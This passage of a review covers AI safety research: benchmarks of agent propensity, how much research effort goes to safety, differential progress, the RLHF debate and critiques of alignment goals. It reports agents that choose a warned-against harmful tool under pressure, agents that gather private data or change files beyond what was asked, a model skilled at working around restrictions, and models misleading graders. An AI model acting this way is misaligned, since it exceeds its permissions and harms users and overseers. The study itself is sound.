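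*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure an agent's tendency to choose harmful tools separately from its skill. The agent can finish its task with either a safe tool or a harmful one, and the instructions explicitly warn it not to use the harmful one. The safe tool keeps returning errors while pressure on the agent builds, for example from a deadline or a shortage of resources. Both tools are described as achieving the same result, so choosing the harmful one isn't a sign of low ability. Sehwag and colleagues found that general capability was largely unrelated to this choice.

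The tested models' behavior differed widely from what they said about safety rules. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool in 15.8% of cases when the tool's name made the harm obvious, and in 59.3% when the name was innocent but the description and warnings were the same. The model had all the information it needed in both versions, which supports the distinction between knowing what is right and tending to do it.

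The most direct evidence that safety and capability can change separately comes from experiments that alter a model's training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers trained agents for safety, then for helpfulness, and scored the two separately. The safety training produced a large gain in safety, 84% of which remained after the helpfulness training. AI models simulated the agents' tools and graded their behaviour, so the result still needs testing in real work. Albayaydh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their review, noting that targeted safety training reduced agents' vulnerability to prompt injection by more than gains in general capability would predict.

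Other results suggest that more capable models can be safer. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that models better at following instructions were generally safer over long computer tasks, especially among commercial models. However, it excluded runs in which the agent failed to finish. Commercial models may also have had more safety training, so capability may not explain the whole difference.

### When better-behaved models carry more risk

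More capable agents can cause harm by doing too much. In *LiveClawBench* (2026), Kimi-K2.7-Code was the best at completing tasks but scored 51.3 out of 100 for safety, behind GLM-5.1's 59.5. In unsafe runs, agents often gathered private information from several services or changed files unnecessarily while carrying out an innocent request. The comparison used only twelve cases. Li and colleagues cite a few other benchmarks in which more capable agents misbehaved more or were easier to manipulate, but they treat this evidence as preliminary because they didn't check the results themselves.

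A model that misbehaves less often can still raise the total risk. If a new hospital agent makes a dangerous change in one task out of 2,000 instead of one in 1,000, but the hospital gives it ten times as many tasks, dangerous changes rise fivefold. Each could also do more damage if the agent has permission to cancel operations as well as sort letters. A property that improves by itself may therefore still need extra work if the stakes rise faster. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* argued that in early 2026 alignment was improving alongside capability, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes.

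That April, Anthropic similarly described its Claude Mythos Preview in a risk report as apparently its best-aligned model so far, but also much more capable than any earlier one and used with more autonomy. The model's skill at software engineering and cybersecurity made it better at working around restrictions. According to the system card, quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, Anthropic believed that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. Alignment scores also don't always rise from one release to the next. In June, Anthropic reported that the newer Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in tests of its behaviour.

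## How much research goes to safety and what researchers want

Making AI systems more capable won't fix every fault, so it matters a lot how many people work on the faults that remain. Companies disclose little about what they spend on safety, so most attempts to measure the effort start with published papers, which anyone can count.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

In 2026 a group of researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. The model sorted each paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract. It labelled 2,328 papers as AI safety, and their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The number of safety papers grew even faster, from 9 to 999, because the conferences also expanded.

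| Subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) | 164 | 7% |
| Eleven other subjects | 267 | 11% |

Adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, before interpretability overtook it. Accuracy doesn't appear because truthfulness and reliability were classed separately, together with explainable AI, which is closely related to interpretability. The 8.3% therefore leaves out some work on the four goals and may include papers that mostly improve capability.

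The language model sorted the papers without their full text, and the researchers describe the border between safety and neighbouring topics as fuzzy. The 2026 figure does not include NeurIPS, which probably affects the number of papers more than the share, since the three conferences have had similar shares. Leaving out work that never went through a conference, such as METR's report on the Hugging Face attack or Anthropic's system cards, is a bigger gap. The count includes only 53 papers on monitoring and 34 on scheming and deception, but much of the work on both appears in company reports and on forums.

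The researchers also checked which safety papers were connected to a listed safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2019, five of the nine were. In 2026, it was 150 of the 954 whose full text they could retrieve, or 16%. Most of the growth therefore came from people outside the established safety groups. Concern about safety may have spread to ordinary academic departments, or more authors may now describe work they would have done anyway as safety. Classifying papers by title and abstract alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

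### What AI companies publish

Finke (2026) tried a similar count for three companies in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and used a language model to classify which were about safety from their titles. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. The decline at Anthropic surprised him given the company's reputation, and he suggested that its product teams might have started to publish more.

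Readers who replied to Finke's cross-post found another likely cause. The count had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company puts many of its safety posts. They also pointed out that companies rarely publish research that improves their best models, since rivals could use it. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of ordinary science, which lowers safety's share of its papers but doesn't reflect how it divides its work on language models.

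Counts of published papers can greatly overstate safety's share of research when companies keep their capabilities work secret. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 work on safety and publish one paper each a year. The other 900 work on capabilities and keep most of their work secret, so they publish only one paper a year for every ten people. The company publishes 190 papers a year, and 53% of them are about safety, although only 10% of its researchers work on safety. Safety's share of the company's computing power might be much smaller than 10%.

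Grant funding doesn't match the number of papers either. Interpretability has the most papers but accounts for only about $1 million in one 2026 table of itemised grants. AI companies pay for much of that work themselves, and their spending isn't recorded as grants.

### A third of budgets and a fifth of computing power

In the best-known proposal for safety spending, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least one third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use, a share they described as comparable to spending on capabilities. They argued that without progress on safety, developers would have to either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind rivals willing to take that risk. They were unsure whether technical work could solve the problems in time, even with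 this funding.

In July 2023 OpenAI had made a more specific promise, to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. The work went to a new Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to that amount. One of them said that nobody had defined how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and nearly all of it in the last year. Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 and folded it into its wider research.

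Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, safety's share of its computing would have shrunk as the company grew, because the promise covered only computing secured by July 2023. If the total then grew fourfold, safety's share would fall from 20% to 5%.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimated that safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research used about 12%.

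The economist Li Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that the estimate covers a single week and depends on best-effort labels. Anthropic plans its computing as one pool and doesn't normally assess it by individual workload. The company also cautions, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so its share of computing doesn't measure total effort.

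Anthropic's 6%, OpenAI's 20% and the proposed third are not directly comparable because each is a share of something different. Anthropic's figure is a share of research computing. If research took two thirds of all its computing, safety would have 4% of the total. OpenAI promised a share of all the computing it had secured, including the chips that serve customers. Bengio and colleagues meant a share of budgets, which also pay for staff, and they defined the work broadly enough to include defences against AI-enabled influence operations and cyberattacks.

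One can still estimate what the third would require. Epoch AI examined spending at Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that most of it went to computing. If computing takes only half of Anthropic's research budget, 6% of that half contributes three percentage points, and about 61% of the remaining research spending would have to go to safety to reach a third. That seems unlikely, but nobody outside the company can check it. Epoch AI couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

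Better accounts may come soon. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every workload with its purpose and the chip-hours it used, then publish the totals. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade it. That would be accurate enough to distinguish a company that uses 66% of its computing for capability research from one that uses 20%, the two cases in their example. It would be much less useful for checking a safety share as small as Anthropic's. Companies also have no target they must meet. Six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, but Gan points out that it sets aside no computing for safety research.

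### What a larger share might buy

Gan also built a model of how much more a company would learn about safety if it spent more computing on it. In his baseline, safety research starts with 5% of the computing. Half of what the company learns needs no dedicated computing at all, for example because it comes from studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so that with a share s

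speed of learning = ½ + ½√(s / 5%)

Doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only 21%. At 20%, the level OpenAI promised, learning is 50% faster, and at one third it is 79% faster. These returns are assumptions that nobody has measured. If they are roughly right, the first few extra percentage points add the most, and a company that doubles its share to 10% gets more than a quarter of the benefit of going to one third.

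If a company takes the extra computing for safety research from customers, they get less service now. If it takes the computing from capability research, better models arrive later, and customers wait longer for the chips that will be freed when that research is finished. Gan compares how much each option reduces the risk of catastrophe for a given loss of service. In his main scenario, where capability research uses half of all computing, taking from customers reduces the risk more, as long as they can use most of the chips that are eventually freed. Taking from capability research works better when it uses more than about 64% of all computing.

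Gan reads Anthropic's 2026 accounts as showing that at least 73% of its computing spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that the computing should be taken from capability research. That conclusion is weaker than the model's logic, because not all of that spending is on capability research and the risk figures come from one invented scenario. Still, it suggests that a safety target should specify what to cut.

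### Most researchers want more safety research

Surveys have long found that many AI researchers want safety research to get higher priority. The proportion was 47% in 2016 and 68% in the survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), although some of the increase may come from a different definition of safety. The largest such survey, run by the research group AI Impacts in 2023, had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of about 15%. In that survey, 70% wanted safety research prioritised more, almost the same proportion as in 2022 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

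This majority doesn't show how much more safety research respondents want, because someone who wants safety's share to rise from 5% to 6% gives the same answer as someone who wants it to rise to a third. Respondents also didn't have to say what the field should give up in return. Wanting more safety research doesn't necessarily mean sharing the public's fears, either. In the same survey, about 55% of respondents thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

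### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out what lies behind such differences. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, and 111 took part, a response rate of about 10%. Their answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. Average answers, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), differed most between safety researchers and everyone else:

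| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

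The last row is the most surprising, because people in industry were the most opposed to the idea that safety work wastes time but also the most inclined to call the risks overstated. These views are compatible, since someone can want an AI tool to be safe without expecting it to escape human control. Overall, only 17% agreed that safety work wastes time, while 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

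Field also asked respondents how well they knew ideas from safety research. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the argument that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

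Field's own data give that explanation limited support. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The influence could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. He also had participants read one of four short texts, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment, and their views hardly changed, though a short text may be too little to teach anyone a new concept. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so another survey could produce quite different results for that group.

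### Which research areas look most promising

Few surveys ask which kinds of safety research deserve funding. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work, and 53 did so, about one in ten. Respondents scored each area they knew from 1 to 5 on two questions. The first, importance, was whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of an AI disaster causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, tractability, was whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average scores to get a promise score out of 25.

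| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |

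With so few raters, the exact order means little. The top area would have dropped to third if one of the three people who rated its importance had given it 4 instead of 5. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had published in these areas and asked them to rate what they knew, so the raters were probably inclined to be optimistic about their own subjects. The score for monitoring agents is the most reliable of the five because it comes from nine people. They gave their ratings by March 2025, well before the incidents of July 2026 made the subject urgent.

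Larger groups of experts have answered other questions. The 272 experts in Saeri, Graham and colleagues' *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) prioritised risks, but more money may not speed up any research on a severe risk. The Singapore Consensus went through several rounds of comments from its contributors, but it was meant to bring together points of broad agreement, so it doesn't show how many researchers would rank its priorities differently.

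The ranking by promise differs greatly from what researchers publish. Six of its top ten areas involve testing for dangerous capabilities, the subject of just 55 of the 2,328 conference papers. Respondents rated parts of interpretability and several kinds of security engineering as highly important but doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much in them. Academics may prefer interpretability partly because they can study it on small open models, while tests for dangerous capabilities often need access to a company's best model and end up in its system card. The conferences may also be right to favour slower work, since a survey about what $10 million could achieve in two years will undervalue research that needs ten years and much more money.

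## Whether safety research also speeds up capabilities

Funding safety research can also speed up progress in capabilities. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make the hospital's agent follow the staff's intentions more closely. The agent becomes safer, but more hospitals will also buy it, and the developer can spend the income on training a more powerful model. Some people who worry about powerful AI therefore think part of today's safety research does more harm than good.

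### The principle of differential progress

Both sides of this dispute mostly accept the principle of differential progress, or advancing safety faster than capabilities. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called it differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He doubted that governments could completely prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up those that reduce the danger. For example, they could promote vaccines and disease sensors and delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

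*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into advice for governments, companies and research funders. It starts from climate change, where advancing low-emission technologies can limit the damage. Similarly, a funder might advance technologies that defend against a danger, make a risky technology safer or replace it. This works only if someone can predict what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. The researchers find that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), makes the same argument under a new name.

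Foresight may be the harder condition to meet. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points out that Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth promoting included superintelligence, partly because it might help defend against nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects few people would include it now. Similarly, a country with a shield against nuclear missiles may be more willing to strike first, even though the shield looks purely defensive.

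Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, turned the principle into a test for individual research projects. The researcher measures how much a new method improves a safety score and how much it improves general capability, such as accuracy on a standard set of images. They call the gain in capability an externality, because it is a side effect that could make the world either safer or more dangerous. They ask researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, and also recommend the stricter rule that safety research should avoid advancing general capabilities at all.

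Their example is anomaly detection, or recognising inputs unlike the model's training data. It would let the hospital's agent detect an unfamiliar kind of letter and pass it to a nurse. More accurate image classifiers tend to detect anomalies better, so a researcher could raise the safety score just by improving accuracy. Other methods improve detection with little effect on accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika consider those a clearer gain for safety. For similar reasons, they advise truthfulness researchers to work on calibration and honesty and leave accuracy to others.

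One objection is that some safety problems appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers have to help build them. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems can be studied without building more capable models, and that the rest of the field will build them anyway.

### A model with two dates

A simple model shows how much the side effect matters. Suppose dangerous capability is 10 years away and adequate safety is 12. A research programme then makes safety progress faster by a fraction s and capability progress faster by a fraction c, starting now. The new waiting times are

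safety: 12 / (1 + s) years

capability: 10 / (1 + c) years

| Programme | Safety arrives | Capability arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | 10 years | Safety is 2 years late |
| Safety +30%, capability +10% | 9.2 | 9.1 | Safety is almost 2 months late |
| Safety +30%, capability +5% | 9.2 | 9.5 | Safety is 3 to 4 months early |
| Safety +30%, capability unchanged | 9.2 | 10 | Safety is 9 months early |

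Safety arrives first only if (1 + s) / (1 + c), the ratio of the two speeds, is greater than 1.2, the ratio of the original waiting times. If the programme speeds up safety by 30%, it can speed up capability by at most about 8% before safety is late again. Adding 60% to safety and 20% to capability would succeed, with safety at 7.5 years and capability at 8.3, although adding 30% and 10%, which are in the same proportion, failed.

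The strict rule of Hendrycks and Mazeika sets c to zero, which looks best in the table, but it could also slow down safety research by ruling out useful projects. If researchers who follow it speed up safety by only 15%, safety arrives after 10.4 years, about five months late. Accepting a 5% side effect to get the full 30% would have been better.

Even the programme that fails does some good, because it cuts the delay from two years to less than two months. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much can go wrong during the delay. The programme also brings dangerous capability forward by eleven months, leaving governments less time to pass laws or otherwise prepare.

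The model treats both dates as known, but nobody knows either to within several years, so a programme can only change the probability that safety comes first. It also treats "adequate safety" as a fixed target, though more capable systems probably need more of it. Apart from the side effect, it treats the two kinds of progress as separate. But researchers may need capable AI systems before they can study the most important faults, and companies may train larger systems sooner if they think they can control them. Finally, using the model requires knowing s and c, which are what people disagree about most.

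### Whether RLHF helped to start a race

RLHF, which trains a model on human judgements of its answers, is the most disputed case. Its side effect on capabilities may not appear in the scores Hendrycks and Mazeika would measure. Alignment training sometimes lowers a model's scores, but it can also make the model much easier to sell because people prefer its answers.

Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought it would help with alignment, a decision he defended in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). When he began, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might go wrong. Christiano argues that somebody had to get the simple version working before people would take seriously its deeper problems, such as models that learn to mislead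 their graders. More ambitious proposals also need much of the same machinery. One of these is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer.

Christiano thinks the effect on capabilities was small, because developers could have got similar results by training models to imitate good conversations, and would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became commercially important. He guesses that his work in those years sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He also thinks that if RLHF had been held back, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and investment would then have risen more abruptly when they found out what it could do.

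Christiano's critics point to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated it had 100 million monthly users within two months, making it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Christiano that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he saw as almost the only difference between it and GPT-3.

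Christiano disagreed about what had changed. The underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, and ChatGPT was free, easy to use and built for conversation. He thought the public was catching up with two years of progress. He also pointed to two versions of OpenAI's model from 2022, one trained with RLHF and the other trained to imitate highly rated answers. In comparisons he had seen, the RLHF version was only modestly better. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

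Ordinary tests of quality might also miss how badly a chatbot behaves when people provoke it, which is what matters to a company. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened and insulted some users in February 2023. Habryka cited it as an example of what companies would have had to sell without RLHF, and called it economically unviable. But it was only a guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, because it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

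The two men disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of it. Christiano accepted that this was plausible. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly to building powerful AI than most investment does. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks.

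These are informal guesses from early 2023, but they give a sense of scale. In the model with two dates, a programme that brought capability forward by eight weeks would still reduce the delay if it brought safety forward by three months. Neither Christiano nor Habryka estimated how far RLHF had brought safety forward, so their figures cover only the capability side of the comparison. Habryka worried more about the number of companies entering the race than about the weeks lost. He expected Google and Microsoft to be less careful than the existing AI laboratories and to make regulation harder. Another reader thought large companies might welcome regulation, since they could afford the costs more easily than smaller rivals.

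Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, extends the criticism from RLHF to alignment work in general, arguing that each improvement makes models more acceptable to customers, governments and the media, which brings in more money and talent. He expects this to continue as models become more powerful, because companies will keep paying for safety work that helps them sell their products. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* similarly describes much alignment research as solving the old problem of building a product that people will pay for. But a fault that puts off customers is often a real fault, and the hospital would be right not to buy an agent that falsifies its records.

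Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts part of this account. He wrote in September 2026 that progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". One of his examples is RLHF, which he calls key to training early AI assistants. The other is chain-of-thought monitoring, where an advance in capability helped safety research instead, because developers could monitor written reasoning only after they had built models that reason in writing. Delaying those models would have delayed this kind of monitoring too, although later models have also made it less reliable.

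Pachocki also expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how confident developers are in their monitoring. If he is right, better monitoring will speed up capabilities even if it doesn't itself make any model more capable, because companies will feel able to train larger models sooner. This would be acceptable if the monitoring were as reliable as they believed, but otherwise they would be moving faster without being any safer.

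### Whether to publish interpretability research

Interpretability research raises a different worry, that showing people how existing models work could help them build better ones. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about the dangers of powerful AI, set out the problem in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He supports the research and thought at the time that it was not close to any insight that would greatly improve capabilities. He also thought the field needed to grow, which secrecy would make harder. But he expected that if researchers ever understood models well enough to make a real difference to safety, they would come across serious capability improvements first. At that point, he argued, they should stop publishing and share their results only with people who have promised not to use them to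 build more powerful systems.

Soares thought it was much more important for people to stop publishing research aimed directly at capabilities than to keep this work secret.

One reply to Soares went further and argued that any effective alignment research is also capability research, since the ability to steer a powerful system is a powerful capability. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether an AI system keeps its values as it improves itself might run small, contained experiments in self-improvement, and a reckless developer could then use whatever techniques worked.

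Others thought Soares had underestimated the harm secrecy would do. One reader argued that a small group could keep interpretability work to itself without losing much if progress comes from one big insight, but that if the work advances as most software does, it needs thousands of users who report faults and add features. The same reader would accept capabilities arriving six months early if, within about five years, everyone who builds models had good tools for looking inside them. Secrecy could also hold back cautious researchers and leave people who don't expect any problem with alignment to build the most advanced systems.

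In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded that the question has no general answer, and that researchers should weigh how much each result helps alignment against how much it could help capabilities. Basic findings about how networks work are a difficult case because they often suggest ways to improve those networks. One reader doubted that interpretability was any more likely than other research to raise capabilities, and saw no reason for special caution unless someone had a specific danger in mind. Another opposed wide publication because improving a model seems easier than understanding it, and far more people have a reason to improve one. That reader preferred invitation-only workshops.

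By then, a few possible examples existed. Hobbhahn and Chan wrote partly out of concern about H3, a language model design intended to handle long texts with less computation than the usual one. Its designers tested their ideas on a task based on induction heads, small circuits that continue a repeated pattern by finding what came next the last time. Anthropic's interpretability researchers had studied these circuits. Hyena, a later design by some of the same researchers as H3, also drew on this work. But it is hard to say how much interpretability research contributed to either design, and most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks have improved them less than making them larger.

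The strongest claim that interpretability has improved capabilities comes from one of the field's defenders, Christopher Potts of Stanford. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he writes that sustained study of attention has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". Attention is the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier words when it processes a new one. Researchers noticed, for example, that models often direct a lot of attention to words that carry little meaning, called attention sinks. Potts counts this research as interpretability even though much of it relied on intuition and informal experiments. He wants the field to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement. His argument is a good answer to people who call interpretability useless, but it also gives Soares's worry more support.

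The studies Potts describes are quite different from the attempt to explain a whole network, which Google DeepMind's team has given up. The deep understanding that Soares thought might become dangerous therefore still seems far off. Most researchers appear to have chosen openness, since they publish more conference papers on interpretability than on any other safety subject. No one has published a good estimate of how much this openness has sped up capabilities.

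### What would have happened anyway

Habryka complained that people who worked on RLHF gave two incompatible defences. They said that their work had made a real difference, and also that companies would have done the same thing without them. Another critic of Christiano turned this into a dilemma, arguing that if RLHF was coming anyway, the early work on it did neither good nor harm, and if it wasn't, the people who developed it are responsible for its effect on capabilities.

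Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, can matter a great deal even if somebody else would have done it eventually. That is true of the harm as well as the benefit. A full defence has to show that the safety result would otherwise have come much later or not at all, and that the capability gain would have come at about the same time anyway, while a critic has to show the reverse.

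| | The capability gain would have come anyway | It would not have |
|---|---|---|
| **The safety result would have come anyway** | Little effect either way | Harm |
| **It would not have** | Benefit | Depends on the sizes of the two effects |

How much the development of RLHF sped up capabilities depends largely on when companies with no interest in alignment would have developed it themselves. If they would have done so in 2022, when chatbots were becoming profitable, OpenAI's early work gave safety researchers several extra years to study the method and brought ChatGPT forward very little. If they would have needed until 2025, the early work also started the commercial race up to three years sooner.

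Christiano thinks the team that built ChatGPT would have found RLHF or something equally good without him, because its leader, John Schulman, specialised in reinforcement learning and wanted to make useful products. Habryka did not accept this as evidence. He thought Schulman was motivated by safety too and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted evidence of RLHF teams at companies with no connection to Christiano's work. The only other laboratory he knew of with such a team before ChatGPT was Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded or joined.

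Because many people work on capabilities, someone is more likely to exploit a published interpretability finding, but someone is also more likely to have reached the same improvement by trial and error. Trial and error may become less likely to produce such improvements as models grow, because it gets more expensive and developers may turn to interpretability for ideas instead. The safety results are less likely than the capability improvements to come without this research, since companies can sell a model without knowing how it works. On present evidence, the case for a net benefit is stronger for published interpretability research than for RLHF, which companies had strong commercial reasons to develop sooner or later.

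## Whether these are the right goals

The disputes so far have mostly been about how to pursue accuracy, robustness, interpretability and alignment, and what else the work might speed up. Other critics doubt that these are the right goals.

### Harms that are already happening

The 2023 letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper on large language models. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected the campaign in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that the institute was worrying about imagined "powerful digital minds" while companies were already doing damage. They accused companies of exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale to build products that enrich a few people. They also said that synthetic media were reinforcing oppression and polluting public information, and that power was becoming concentrated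 among a few people. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought that fearmongering overshadowed them.

Gebru and colleagues also objected to how the letter described AI, because people who think of a chatbot as a mind trust it too much and blame it instead of the company that built it. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and model designs and hold them accountable for what their products do. They agreed with the institute that unelected technology leaders should not decide the future of AI, but they didn't want academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money to decide it either. They wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as immigrants who face automated border controls, artists whose work companies have taken, and workers traumatized by filtering a model's outputs.

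Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Sasha Luccioni, a research scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, described the letter as "essentially misdirection" in an interview that the blog Birchtree quotes. She wanted more openness from companies about training data and capabilities, or laws on where and when people may use language models.

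One reply is that the same work can serve both concerns. O'Reilly's essay *Pause AI?* shares the critics' suspicion of the letter and argues that we already know how to solve most of the long-term problems, because the solutions begin with justice and fairness today. If people can audit a system, and its makers document its data and answer for its mistakes, it should be less likely to do harm of any kind.

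The hospital's referral agent is a useful test of this reply. Suppose one urgent patient in ten has a doctor who writes poor English. The agent recognises 77% of these patients as urgent, compared with 97% of the others. Its overall rate of 95% looks excellent, but it misses patients in the smaller group almost eight times as often. An interpretability tool then shows that the agent rates patients as less urgent when their doctors' letters contain spelling mistakes. This finding is valuable because the hospital can now retrain the agent and check each group separately. Work on robustness might have fixed the same fault, since a badly written letter is an unusual input.

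But an explanation doesn't make anyone act on it. A manager who is content with 95% can leave the agent as it is, and the patients, who have never seen the explanation, can't object. The O'Reilly essay gives a real example. Its author had read that police were using face recognition in which over 90% of the matches were false, and was dismayed that the people responsible still defended it. Besides transparency, the essay therefore calls for a rapid process to release people whom the police have wrongly jailed and correct their records, and for penalties too large for a company to treat as a cost of doing business.

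The reply doesn't work for some of the other harms. Nobody could tell from a model's behaviour whether the company that built it paid its data workers fairly. Power might become more concentrated as the four goals are met, because every hospital would want to buy the one agent that was accurate, robust, interpretable and aligned. So the goals help with discrimination, as long as somebody has the power to demand a repair, but they do little about labour or ownership.

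Calling the dangers hypothetical has become harder to defend since 2023, because OpenAI's agents attacked real companies in July 2026. The point about accountability has held up much better. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues, which is close to what Gebru and colleagues wrote about digital minds. The two kinds of concern can also lead to the same demand. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) treats the recent reports of AI's destructive power as a reason for both fear and aggressive regulation.

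The claim that worry about the future distracts people from the present is harder to assess. Safety research has grown at the main conferences, but that growth doesn't show what other work it displaced, if any. The 2023 statement asserts that the distraction exists but doesn't measure it.

### Aligned with whom

A hospital manager may want an AI agent to shorten the queue, while patients want the sickest seen first. The developer also wants the hospital to renew its contract. In practice, the developer decides first whose interests the agent serves, because it chooses the graders and writes the principles for training. Customers then have some influence because they can buy a different agent, but patients neither train the agent nor pay for it.

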